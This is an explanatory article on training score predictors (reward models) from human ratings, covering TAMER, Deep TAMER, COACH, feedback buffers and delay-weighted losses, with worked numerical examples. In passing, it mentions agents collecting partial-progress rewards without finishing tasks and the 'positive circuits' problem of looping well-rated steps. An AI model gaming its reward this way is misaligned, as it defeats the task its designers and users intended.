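# Training score predictors on noisy human ratings of stored transitions

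## What is a score predictor, and what does it learn from?

A score predictor, or scorer, is a model that estimates the rating a person would give to a piece of behaviour. The person watches an agent, which may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, and rates some of what it does. A learning algorithm fits the scorer to those ratings. The scorer can then rate behaviour that nobody has watched, so the agent can keep learning from its output after the person stops giving ratings. Such a model is also commonly called a "reward model" or a "human reinforcement function". The idea and most of the vocabulary come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

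### States, actions and rewards

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 online workers to rate a robot arm that had to reach and press a green button. The task is very simple, which makes it a useful example.

The *state* is the information the agent has about its current situation. For the arm, that is the positions of the gripper and the button. An *action* is one of the agent's choices, which for the arm are left, right, backward, forward and down. Each move covers four or five centimetres, and the distance varies because the robot's movements are imprecise. A *transition* is one recorded step, made up of the state, the action and the state that followed. Yu and colleagues cut their recordings into three-second clips that each showed a single action, so a worker who rated a clip was rating one transition. The *policy* is the agent's rule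 for choosing actions. For each state, it may specify one action or give each of the five moves a probability.

A *reward* is a number attached to a transition that helps define the task. Before the study, the researchers had partly trained the arm on their own reward function. It gave 0.4 to 0.5 for moving toward the button, −0.4 to −0.5 for moving away, −1 for going down in the wrong place and +10 for pressing the button. Rewards like these, which come from the task itself rather than from anyone's opinion of the behaviour, are called *environment rewards*.

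The *return* is the total reward over an *episode*, one attempt at the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count for less. The algorithm multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, two good moves worth 0.5 each, followed by a press worth 10, give a return of 0.5 + 0.45 + 8.1 = 9.05. If the arm first moves in the wrong direction, the return drops to about 7.6. A standard reinforcement learning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

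### Why ask a person?

Somebody had to write that reward function, which was easy for the button because a program can measure the distance between gripper and button. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples where the right function is much less obvious, a robot that helps around the house and a car in a busy city. If only final success is rewarded, the agent may wander for a very long time before it sees any reward. One could add rewards for partial progress, but agents have learned to collect those without ever finishing the job.

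Another option is to show the agent what to do, but this requires a person who can do it. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that many robots have too many moving parts for anyone to steer through a simple interface, and that flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Someone who can't fly one can still see that it is wobbling. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the trainer has to judge the behaviour accurately but doesn't have to be good at performing it. The agent can therefore outperform its trainer. In the Atari game Bowling, people who trained an agent with the method from *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) often ended up with one that scored higher than they did.

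Judging can also be hard. Zhang and colleagues note that when a simulated body has many joints and no human shape, a person may be unable to tell whether a particular movement was good. The case for ratings is strongest where an ordinary observer can see how good a step is, as with the button.

### Forms of rating

The simplest rating is a good/bad signal. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) lists several variants: any number between −1 and 1, a label of "correct" or "wrong", and praise with no way to express disapproval. People have given these ratings through buttons, speech, gestures and brain signals.

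Half of the workers in the button study clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half picked a number from 0 to 10. A scale can express that one move was much better than another, but nobody knows how far apart the numbers are to the rater. The step from 3 to 5 may feel bigger or smaller than the step from 5 to 7. The researchers left out negative numbers because a scale with a negative half encourages people to sort moves into good and bad before they pick a number. Using the scale took hardly any extra time. Sessions averaged 29 minutes and 22 seconds with two buttons and 29 minutes and 56 seconds with eleven.

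People can also give finer signals. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog with a slider that they set after every step. The slider ran from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. In reward sketching, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe, a person watches a recording and uses the mouse to draw a curve whose height gives a value for every time step.

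If raters can choose when to respond, they may leave a step unrated because they found it unremarkable or because they didn't notice it. Knox and Stone's algorithm makes no update when it receives no signal, because the trainer may not be paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result.

A rating can also cover a *segment* (a short run of consecutive transitions) or a whole episode. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a 0 to 10 score for complete episodes. One of its tasks is a simulated button press with 300 steps, so a single score covers 300 transitions. Rating many steps at once saves the rater a great deal of tedious work and lets them see how things turned out. But the score doesn't show which steps earned it, so it is much harder to learn from than ratings of single steps.

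Language models fit the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the pair counts as a single transition. No later state matters, so no planning is needed. Kaufmann and colleagues list this framing as a "bandit problem", the standard name for a decision problem with only one step. One could instead treat each word as a separate action, but a rating of the response would then cover an entire episode, with the same uncertainty about which part led to the rating.

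### The scorer and its store of ratings

Knox and Stone suppose that the trainer has in mind a function H that assigns a rating to any action a in any state s. Nobody can observe H directly, so the score predictor, Ĥ(s,a), estimates it. The predictor takes a state and an action as input and outputs a predicted rating. It may be a simple weighted sum of features or a deep neural network.

The scorer has to generalise because the ratings never cover every combination of state and move. The arm has 700 possible states and five moves, or 3,500 combinations. The workers saw 200 clips, but the second hundred repeated the first, so their ratings covered at most 100 combinations, fewer than 3 per cent. For the rest, Ĥ has to infer scores from similar combinations. If moving left was good from one position, it is probably also good from two centimetres further back.

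The ratings go into a *feedback buffer*, together with the transitions they may refer to. Liu and colleagues keep this separate from the *policy buffer*, which holds the transitions from which a reinforcement learning agent learns how to act. The policy buffer grows with every step the agent takes, while the feedback buffer grows only when a person rates something. Because their system keeps the old scores, the teacher can also go back and correct any that now seem wrong.

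Training draws a *mini-batch*, a small random sample, from the feedback buffer. For each of the n transitions in the sample, the algorithm compares the scorer's prediction with the rating h that the person gave, squares the difference, and averages:

L = (1/n) · Σᵢ (Ĥ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − hᵢ)²

Suppose a mini-batch holds three moves that the rater scored 8, 2 and 7, and the scorer predicts 6, 3 and 7. The squared errors are 4, 1 and 0, and their average is about 1.67. The algorithm adjusts the scorer's parameters slightly to reduce this average, then repeats with another mini-batch. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so one error of 4 points adds as much to the total as sixteen errors of 1 point.

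The formula needs only a small change for ratings of segments. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) use ratings from 1 to 10 for segments of up to 50 steps. They sum the scorer's outputs over each segment and compare the total with the segment's single rating.

### Three readings of the same number

Suppose a rater gives the arm's last move a 7. The formula above treats the 7 as a target to predict but doesn't specify what it measures. An agent that will act on the prediction needs an interpretation of the rating, and methods differ in which one they use. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) compare the main options in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*.

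A rating can be read as **a direct judgement of the action**. On this reading, the rater has already considered where the action leads, and a 7 judges the action as a whole. Shah and colleagues formalise the simplest version as a 1 if the action is the one the trainer wanted and a 0 otherwise. Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, treats graded ratings the same way, so the agent picks the action with the highest predicted rating and does no further planning. The score predictor therefore only has to rank the actions available in each state correctly. It can be quite wrong about the size of the ratings, and adding 3 points to all of them wouldn't change which action the agent picks.

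The 7 can be treated as **a reward to be summed over time**, like an environment reward, with the agent looking for the policy with the highest return. Any existing reinforcement learning algorithm can use such a reward, but the size of the ratings and the position of zero now matter. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 10 and there is no discounting. An arm that goes straight to the button in five moves, each rated 10, collects 50 points. An arm that wanders for twenty moves, each rated 4, collects 80. The second arm gets the higher return even though the rater plainly preferred the first.

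Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found this problem with real trainers. People tend to give more positive than negative feedback, so an agent that values the future highly can collect more reward by repeating a loop of well-rated steps than by reaching the goal, which ends the episode. They call this the "positive circuits" problem. They also noticed that nearly all earlier work on learning from human ratings used a lower γ than is usual for environment rewards, and the problem helps explain why. At γ = 0 the agent ignores future ratings, so the summed reading is the same as the direct one.

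**An advantage.** The third possibility is that people rate a move against what they have come to expect from this agent. Write Q^π(s,a) for the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows its policy π afterwards, and V^π(s) for the return to expect if it follows π from the start. The advantage is the difference:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

A harmless sideways move has a positive advantage if the arm nearly always moves away from the button, but a negative one once the arm has learned to head for the button. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, which would explain why trainers stop praising actions that have become routine.

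MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with the virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. For two episodes the dog either walked straight through the green, took a safe detour, or took the best route, and participants knew beforehand which kind of dog they had. In the third episode every dog took the detour. Participants rated the first step of that detour +9.8 on average if their dog had previously walked through the green, −18.3 if it had taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route.

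People gave the same action in the same state ratings of opposite signs, which is hard to explain with a fixed H(s,a). The advantage formula does not fully fit either, because a dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero on that step, yet people still rated it negatively. They seem to have considered both the ideal route and the dog's history.

If ratings are advantages, they depend on the agent's current policy, so those in the feedback buffer go out of date as the agent improves. A score predictor Ĥ(s,a) can't account for this because it has no input for the policy. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues built on the advantage reading, avoids the problem by using each rating to adjust the policy directly, without a scorer. Shah and colleagues prove that a variant of COACH converges under all three readings, provided that the trainer is consistent. However, Zhang and colleagues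 report that in tests with synthetic ratings, convergence of the usual algorithms depended critically on whether the ratings had the meaning each algorithm was designed for.

### Ratings and comparisons

Much work on learning from people uses comparisons instead of ratings. A person sees two pieces of behaviour and says which is better, and training fits a model to these choices, usually with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. Comparisons need no scale, so raters cannot disagree about what a 7 means, and Kaufmann and colleagues judge them generally easier to give and less prone to bias and inconsistency. But each comparison carries little information. A strict choice does not show how much better the winner was, as Wilde, Biyik and colleagues (2022) observe in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, and it relates only the two items in the pair. Scores relate every item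 to every other, so twenty scored episodes contain up to 190 comparisons, and Liu and colleagues use scores this way. Converting comparisons into scores is harder, because a list of choices fixes an order but no zero point.

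## How is the predictor trained from a store of rated transitions?

The squared-error formula leaves open when to apply it and to which ratings. The earliest scorers learned once from each new rating and then discarded it. Storing the ratings and training on them repeatedly became worthwhile when researchers replaced simple weighted sums with neural networks, which have many more parameters to fit from the same number of ratings.

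### TAMER: one update per rating

Knox and Stone (2008) developed their method, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), on Tetris. Pieces made of four blocks drop into a grid ten columns wide, every completed row disappears, and the game ends when the pile reaches the top. Success is measured by the number of rows, or lines, the player clears.

The scorer is a weighted sum:

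Ĥ(s,a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₂f₂₂

The 22 board features include the height of each column and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. Each f is the change a placement would cause in one feature, so the scorer represents an action only by its effect on the board. If the weight on holes is −2, each hole created lowers the placement's predicted rating by 2 points.

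All weights start at zero, so at first the agent places pieces at random. The trainer watches a piece land and may press a key for approval or disapproval. The program compares this rating, h, with its prediction for the placement and corrects every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · (h − Ĥ(s,a)) · fᵢ

The step size α is a small constant and the only setting Knox and Stone had to tune by hand. The rule is gradient descent on the squared error. The slope of (Ĥ − h)² with respect to wᵢ is −2(h − Ĥ)fᵢ, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the error, and α absorbs the factor of 2. Features that the placement didn't change keep their old weights. If the trainer presses nothing, no weights change.

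To choose a move, the program works out the board that each legal placement would produce, predicts the rating for each placement, and picks the one with the highest, breaking ties at random. Each rating takes effect one turn late, so the agent can repeat a mistake once before the trainer's disapproval changes the weights.

Reinforcement learning agents usually take some random actions to discover better ones, but TAMER normally doesn't. Knox and Stone argued in 2009 that random actions are unnecessary because a good trainer keeps penalising an unwanted action until its predicted rating falls below another action's, and the agent then tries that one. The argument fails for good actions that the trainer doesn't know about, so they recommend adding some exploration to find these.

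### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science. Each did two practice runs, and the results come from the third. By their third game, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. In Knox and Stone's comparison, the best earlier method that also learned from step to step needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines.

TAMER reached a mediocre level of play fastest, but slower methods eventually cleared far more lines per game. One that alternated between evaluating and improving its policy reached 3,183 lines per game after 1,500 games, though it learned nothing in the first 100. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new policies from the most successful old ones, made no progress in the first 500 games but reached 586,103 lines per game after 3,000.

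More ratings would probably not have closed the gap. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suspected that the constant step size was one cause. They also suggested that a weighted sum of these features might be good enough to describe an excellent policy but not to predict a person's ratings. Some of the much stronger players used the same kind of weighted sum, so weights that play far better exist, but fitting the ratings did not produce them.

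The average is also less precise than its two decimal places suggest, because Tetris pieces are chosen at random and there were only nine agents. One agent happened to clear 809 lines in its ninth game, which added about 90 lines to the group's average.

Knox and Stone also test the method on a faster task, Mountain Car. A car must get from a valley to the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak to climb straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. The agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to rate single actions, so for this task they spread each rating over several recent transitions.

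Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, with the first agent as practice. Knox and Stone compared the human-trained agents with two copies of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learned from an environment reward of −1 per step. They tuned one copy to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. The human-trained agents beat the first copy throughout. They beat the second for five episodes, after which the two were about level. Over all 20 episodes, the human-trained agents lost less total reward than either copy.

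The agents' performance depended heavily on the trainer. Agents from the five best trainers stayed ahead of both Sarsa(λ) agents, while those from the five worst did somewhat worse than the Sarsa(λ) agent tuned for 20 episodes. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, so technical knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

### From features to pixels

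A weighted sum suited Tetris because earlier researchers had worked out which features of the board matter. In raw images, the only inputs are pixels, and the brightness of one pixel has almost no fixed relation to whether an action is good. Warnell and colleagues therefore used a deep neural network as the scorer and called the result Deep TAMER.

They tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The player moves a character up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. The player has four possible actions at each moment: up, down, bowl and do nothing. The state consists of the two latest screens, each 160 by 160 pixels in greyscale, or 51,200 numbers in total.

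About a thousand ratings are too few to train a network with that many inputs, so the researchers trained most of the network beforehand, without any ratings. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an *encoder* compresses each state to 100 numbers and a *decoder* rebuilds the original screens from them. Both were trained to minimise the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, using screens from a simulated agent that acted at random. The researchers then fixed the encoder's 76,035 parameters and attached the part that would be trained on people's ratings.

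This kind of pre-training doesn't prioritize the parts of the screen that matter in the game. A ball covers very few pixels, so an encoder could lose it and still reconstruct most of the screen quite well. The encoder evidently kept enough information in this case, but a game whose important objects are smaller, or appear only in skilled play, might need a better pre-training method.

The part that learns from ratings is small, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions, for a total of roughly 2,000 parameters. One pass through the network predicts the ratings of all four actions. For a rating of "up", the algorithm computes an error only at the "up" output, but the other predictions can still shift slightly because all four outputs share the layers below.

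### The Deep TAMER loop

At each time step the program does the following:

1. It reads the current state and takes the action with the highest predicted rating.
2. It records the state, the action, and the times at which the step began and ended.
3. If the trainer has just given a rating, it pairs that rating with every transition from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier and adds the pairs to the feedback buffer.
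4. It immediately updates the scorer on these new pairs.
5. On every tenth step, whether or not there is a new rating, it draws several stored ratings at random, together with all their paired transitions, and updates the scorer on those.

A single rating produces many pairs because the moment the trainer had in mind is unknown. The game ran at about 20 steps per second, so the window covers about 76 transitions. The loss multiplies each pair's squared error by a delay weight, so unlikely matches count less.

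The immediate update lets the trainer see a response to the latest rating, but most updates come from the buffer. Warnell and colleagues observed about one rating per 25 steps, so 100 steps produce about four updates from new ratings and ten from stored ones. A 15-minute session has about 18,000 steps and therefore about 1,800 updates from the buffer.

### One training step in numbers

Take the robot arm from the button study, and give it the simplest possible scorer:

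Ĥ = b + w·x

Here x is 1 for a move toward the button, 0 for a sideways move and −1 for a move away. Suppose training so far has produced b = 5 and w = 1. The feedback buffer holds three ratings: 8 for a move toward the button, 2 for a move away and 4 for a sideways move. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each rating is known to refer to one particular transition, so every delay weight is 1.

The algorithm draws a mini-batch of two transitions, the move toward the button and the sideways move. The scorer predicts 6 and 5. Subtracting the ratings from these predictions gives errors of −2 and +1, so the average squared error is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

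The next step is to find how this average changes with each parameter. For a batch of two, the slope for w is the sum of each error times its x, or (−2)(1) + (1)(0) = −2. The slope for b is the sum of the errors, or −1. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm moves each parameter against its slope:

w = 1 − 0.1·(−2) = 1.2

b = 5 − 0.1·(−1) = 5.1

The new predictions for the two moves are 6.3 and 5.1, and the batch's average squared error falls from 2.5 to 2.05. If the next batch contains the move away and the sideways move, the same calculation gives w = 1.39 and b = 4.8.

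| Stored move | Rating | Prediction at start | After first batch | After second batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the button | 8 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.19 |
| Away from it | 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 3.41 |
| Sideways | 4 | 5 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| *Average squared error* | | *3.00* | *2.57* | *1.97* |

The first step made the prediction for the sideways move slightly worse, although that move was in the batch. It shares the parameter b with the move toward the button, whose larger error pushed b upward. The prediction for the move away improved even though that move wasn't in the batch, because it shares w with the move toward the button. Training a neural network has the same kind of side effects, spread over thousands of parameters, and they let the network score transitions that nobody has rated.

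After two batches, the scorer still predicts only 6.19 for a move that the rater scored 8. Many more batches from the same three ratings would bring w close to 3 and b close to 4.67, with no extra work for the rater. The average squared error would then be about 0.22, the lowest this scorer can reach. A larger step size would speed up training, but the scorer's predictions would shift sharply toward the ratings in the most recent batch.

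### Why store the ratings?

Fifteen minutes of training produced on the order of 1,000 ratings, about half the number of parameters to be trained. TAMER would have made one small update per rating. Deep TAMER stores the ratings, so it can keep learning at a steady rate even when the trainer pauses. Warnell and colleagues set no limit on the size of the buffer, so the first rating of a session remains available until the end.

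Random sampling uses early ratings much more than late ones, because they are available for longer and at first there are few others to draw from. Suppose ratings arrive evenly and each batch draws m of them. There are 2.5 batches per new rating, so a rating given at minute t of a 15-minute session will be drawn about 2.5·m·ln(15/t) times on average. That is 6.8m draws for a rating given at minute 1, but only about 1m for one given at minute 10. The immediate update on each new rating offsets this imbalance only slightly. Knox and Stone recommended learning methods that favour recent ratings instead, because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved.

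The buffer comes from reinforcement learning, where it is used somewhat differently. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate each action's expected return. They stored the last million frames of play with the environment rewards and trained on random batches of 32 transitions, a technique called *experience replay*. In score-predictor terms, their store is a policy buffer.

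A Q-network partly learns from its own output. The target for a transition from s to s′ with reward r is

r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The second term is an estimate by an earlier version of the same network, so the targets change as training goes on. The agent's choices also determine which data it collects next. If the network comes to favour moving left, nearly all new data will come from the left side of the screen. Mnih and colleagues warn that such feedback loops can trap the network in a poor solution or even make its estimates diverge. Random batches from a long history dampen these effects, and they break up runs of nearly identical frames.

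The targets in a feedback buffer are a person's ratings, which stay the same as the scorer changes. Training is therefore ordinary supervised learning, with much less risk of the estimates diverging. Warnell and colleagues accordingly say that they use their buffer to make up for sparse feedback, whereas deep reinforcement learning uses replay to prevent instability.

This contrast is slightly overstated. Mnih and colleagues also listed data reuse among their reasons, and the textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives it alongside the smoother mix of data. Deep TAMER also has a feedback loop, since the trainer can rate only what the agent chooses to do. Later work still supports the main point. The Q-learning algorithm in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) remains stable without a large replay buffer because it normalises the values inside the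 network and collects fresh data from many copies of the game at once. A method that learns from one person's ratings can't get fresh data that way.

### The Bowling experiment

Nine people trained Deep TAMER agents. Each first played two complete games so the researchers could measure how well they bowled, then practised giving ratings for ten minutes. The researchers then reset the agent for the real session, which lasted 15 minutes. Another nine people followed the same procedure with the original TAMER, which used a linear scorer on the same screens.

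After seven minutes, the average Deep TAMER agent scored higher than the trainers' own average. By the end, it had also passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier Atari study. Six of the nine agents outscored their own trainers, and the other three roughly matched them. The linear version learned nothing useful. Two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Double DQN and A3C, also made no progress in 15 minutes, and in earlier work they had failed at Bowling even after 50 to 100 million steps.

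The game's delayed reward helps explain why people had such an advantage. Bowling gives points only at the end of a turn, which spans more than 200 frames, as the example in *RUDDER* (2018) illustrates. An algorithm that learns from the score must work out which actions during the turn mattered, whereas a trainer who sees the pins fall knows that the aim and spin were responsible and reacts within a few seconds.

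Warnell and colleagues plausibly attribute TAMER's failure to its linear scorer, but TAMER and Deep TAMER also differed in other ways. TAMER had no buffer and used each rating only once. It also compared each rating with the weighted sum of predictions over the recent transitions, while Deep TAMER compares the rating with each prediction separately. The experiment didn't include a deep scorer trained without a buffer, so we can't tell from the results how much replay contributed.

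"Better than the trainer" is also a modest standard, because the trainers were not experts and two games give only a rough measure of anyone's ability. The 15 minutes also exclude the practice session and the encoder's pre-training. Nine trainers per method and a single game are too few to show how widely the approach works, particularly because Bowling has only four actions and short turns that are easy to judge. The researchers used only one game and chose most settings by intuition because human training time is hard to obtain. In a later experiment, in *CREW* (2024), 50 people trained agents on Bowling and two other games, using a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions.

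### Bowling since then

Reinforcement learning without human ratings has since caught up. *Agent57* (2020) lists 251 points for the agent of that name and 260 for another program, MuZero. Random play earns about 23 points, the benchmark's human reference is 161, and the maximum is 270. But the best scores took a very large amount of play. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues found that Agent57 was still close to random after a billion frames, and presented a more efficient agent called MEME. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025) and *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) give scores for several algorithms after less play. The table converts frames into time at the console's normal 60 frames per second.

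| Frames | Playing time | Bowling scores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 46 hours | DQN 29, Rainbow 44, DreamerV3 101 | *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* |
| 200 million | 39 days | DQN 30, Rainbow 43, DreamerV3 250, MEME 265 | Clark and colleagues |
| 1 billion | 193 days | Agent57 34 | Kapturowski and colleagues |
| 90 billion | 48 years | Agent57 240 | Kapturowski and colleagues |

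The test conditions differ slightly between rows, but too little to matter for gaps this large. DQN and Rainbow, a stronger descendant of it, barely improved between 10 and 200 million frames. More play doesn't help an algorithm that never learns which actions earned the points. DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, eventually reaches the human reference, but it was still well below it after 46 hours of play.

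The original claim that reinforcement learning fails at Bowling is therefore out of date. Training with a person watching still takes far less playing time, a quarter of an hour instead of days or weeks. For a simulated game, training without a person is often more practical, since a computer can run many copies at high speed and nobody has to watch them. A physical robot can't be sped up in the same way, and its mistakes may be expensive, so 15 minutes of ratings seem much more worthwhile for robots.

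## Which transition does a rating refer to?

The worked example with the robot arm assumed that each rating belonged to one known transition. This is realistic if people rate short clips or if the agent acts slowly. Knox and Stone report that a trainer can rate a specific action when steps are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps per second. A programmer can slow down a simulation, but this may change the character of the task, and it is impossible with a real helicopter in flight.

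In a fast task, the agent has already taken other actions by the time the rating arrives. MacGlashan and colleagues put people's usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The Mountain Car agent acts every 150 milliseconds, so a key pressed 0.6 seconds after a mistake comes four actions late. If the algorithm attaches the disapproval to the current action, it may punish the agent for correcting the mistake. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that ratings can do more harm than good when an algorithm treats them as immediate.

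### Delay weights

Knox and Stone treat the delay between a transition and its rating as random. They pick a probability density f(x) for a delay of x seconds and assume that each rating refers to exactly one transition. They expect this assumption to fail sometimes, but think it does little harm because the rating is still spread over recent transitions.

Suppose a transition lasted from time t₀ to time t₁, and the rating arrived at time T. A rater with a delay of x was responding to what happened at T − x. That moment lies within the transition if

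t₀ ≤ T − x ≤ t₁, or equivalently T − t₁ ≤ x ≤ T − t₀

The delay weight is the probability of a delay in that range:

w = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = T − t₁ to x = T − t₀

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. The density is then 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second inside that range and zero outside it. If a rating arrives just as an action ends, the weights are as follows.

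| Action | Time before the rating | Part between 0.2 and 0.6 s | Delay weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The weights add up to 1 because the rating has to refer to one of these actions. Nothing from the last 0.2 seconds gets any weight, since Knox and Stone assume that people can't respond that fast. They cite response times that the psychologist William Hockley measured in 1984. In Hockley's visual search task, people took longer to answer when they had more items to look through, so the right distribution also depends on how hard the judgement is.

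The formula uses only timing, so it doesn't distinguish a decisive action from an idle one. The scorer has to learn that difference from many ratings.

### Two losses, two answers

TAMER and Deep TAMER both use delay weights, but they put them in different places. TAMER compares the rating h with the weighted sum of its predictions for the whole window:

(h − Σⱼ wⱼ · Ĥ(sⱼ, aⱼ))²

Deep TAMER compares the rating with each prediction separately and then weights the squared errors:

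Σⱼ wⱼ · (Ĥ(sⱼ, aⱼ) − h)²

TAMER's window loss is zero when the weighted average of the predictions equals the rating, even if no single prediction does. Deep TAMER's per-transition loss pulls every prediction in the window toward the rating.

Suppose the robot arm moves toward the button and then quickly sideways. A rating of 5 arrives, and each move has a delay weight of 0.5. Later the rater sees the sideways move on its own and gives it a 2, with a weight of 1. A is the predicted score for the move toward the button, and B is the predicted score for the sideways move.

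The window loss is (5 − 0.5A − 0.5B)² + (2 − B)². Both terms are zero when A = 8 and B = 2.

The per-transition loss is 0.5(A − 5)² + 0.5(B − 5)² + (B − 2)². The best A is 5. The best B is the weighted average of the ratings paired with that move, (0.5·5 + 1·2)/1.5 = 3.

| | Toward the button | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Window loss | 8 | 2 |
| Per-transition loss | 5 | 3 |

Warnell and colleagues chose the per-transition loss because they thought it better reflected the idea that a rating applies to an individual action. But even if a rating does apply to one action, the window loss can separate neighbouring actions that the per-transition loss blurs together, given correct delay weights and enough varied data. If the moves deserve 8 and 2, and the rater is equally likely to mean either one, the pair gets an 8 half the time and a 2 half the time, which averages 5. Squared error fits the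 average, so the window loss still arrives at the correct 8 and 2, while the per-transition loss still gives 5 and 3.

The per-transition loss works better when the weights are wrong. If the rater always meant the move toward the button, the correct values are 5 for that move and 2 for the sideways move. The per-transition loss is then off by one point on the sideways move, while the window loss is off by three on the move toward the button. The window loss can also produce predictions outside the rating scale. If the pair had been rated 9, its prediction for the move toward the button would have been 16 out of 10. A flexible scorer trained with the per-transition loss predicts weighted averages of the ratings, so its predictions for the transitions it was trained on stay within the scale.

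People's delays are never known exactly, so that robustness is a decent reason to prefer Deep TAMER's version, though its designers gave a different one. The Bowling experiment can't confirm this benefit because it changed both the loss and the network.

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) used a third arrangement to teach navigation to a wheeled robot called Nexi. Each press of a remote control counted as +1 or −1. The algorithm divided that number among recent transitions, and each transition's total became its training target. Two quick presses of approval therefore raise the target, whereas the per-transition loss treats them as two ratings with the same target.

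Nexi also added a delay, because it took a while to start moving visibly after switching to a new action. The trainer could therefore be rating one action when the robot had already recorded the next. Knox and colleagues made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see what they were rating. A delay distribution based only on human reaction times would not have accounted for the robot's delay.

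### Waiting for the pins to fall

In Bowling, the trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their ratings came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result.

Warnell and colleagues assumed a uniform delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds. The stretch from 2 to 4 seconds takes up 2 of those 3.8 seconds and gets 53 per cent of the weight. They also tried a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, Gamma(2.0, 0.28). If the two numbers are its shape and scale, the density is

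f(x) = (x / 0.28²) · e^(−x/0.28)

This delay distribution peaks at 0.28 seconds and has a mean of 0.56 seconds, which is reasonable for a simple reaction. The probability of a delay longer than x seconds is (1 + x/0.28) · e^(−x/0.28), which is 0.0064 at 2 seconds.

| Time before the rating | Uniform(0.2, 4) | Gamma(2.0, 0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.2 s | 0% | 16% |
| 0.2 to 2 s | 47% | 83% |
| 2 to 4 s | 53% | 0.6% |

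The Gamma distribution as written conflicts with Knox and Stone's rule about the last 0.2 seconds. Removing that part of the distribution and rescaling the rest raises the share for 2 to 4 seconds to only about 0.8 per cent.

The difference is large for a single action, which in this game lasted only 0.05 seconds. A throw three seconds before the rating gets a weight of 0.013 under the uniform distribution and about 0.00004 under the Gamma, about 300 times less. With the Gamma, the scorer would learn almost nothing about the throw in a 15-minute session, and nearly all the weight would go to steps when the ball was already well on its way.

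Warnell and colleagues compared nine trainers who used the uniform distribution with eight who used the Gamma, and the agents trained with the uniform distribution scored better. Seventeen trainers is a small sample, and trainers differ a lot, but a 300-fold difference in weight makes the explanation easy to believe. The experiment doesn't show that the uniform distribution is best, even for Bowling, because one concentrated between 2 and 4 seconds might have done better.

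The paper gives the uniform distribution's lower bound as 0.2 seconds in its method description and 0.28 seconds in this comparison. Using 0.28 raises the share for 2 to 4 seconds only from 53 to 54 per cent, so the discrepancy is harmless.

### Shifting every rating by a constant

In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), trainers hover a mouse over a rating area the whole time, which produces a number at every step. Instead of using a window, the program moves the entire stream of ratings back by a fixed interval. This puts all the probability in the formula on a single delay, so one transition has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0. With these weights, TAMER's loss and Deep TAMER's are identical.

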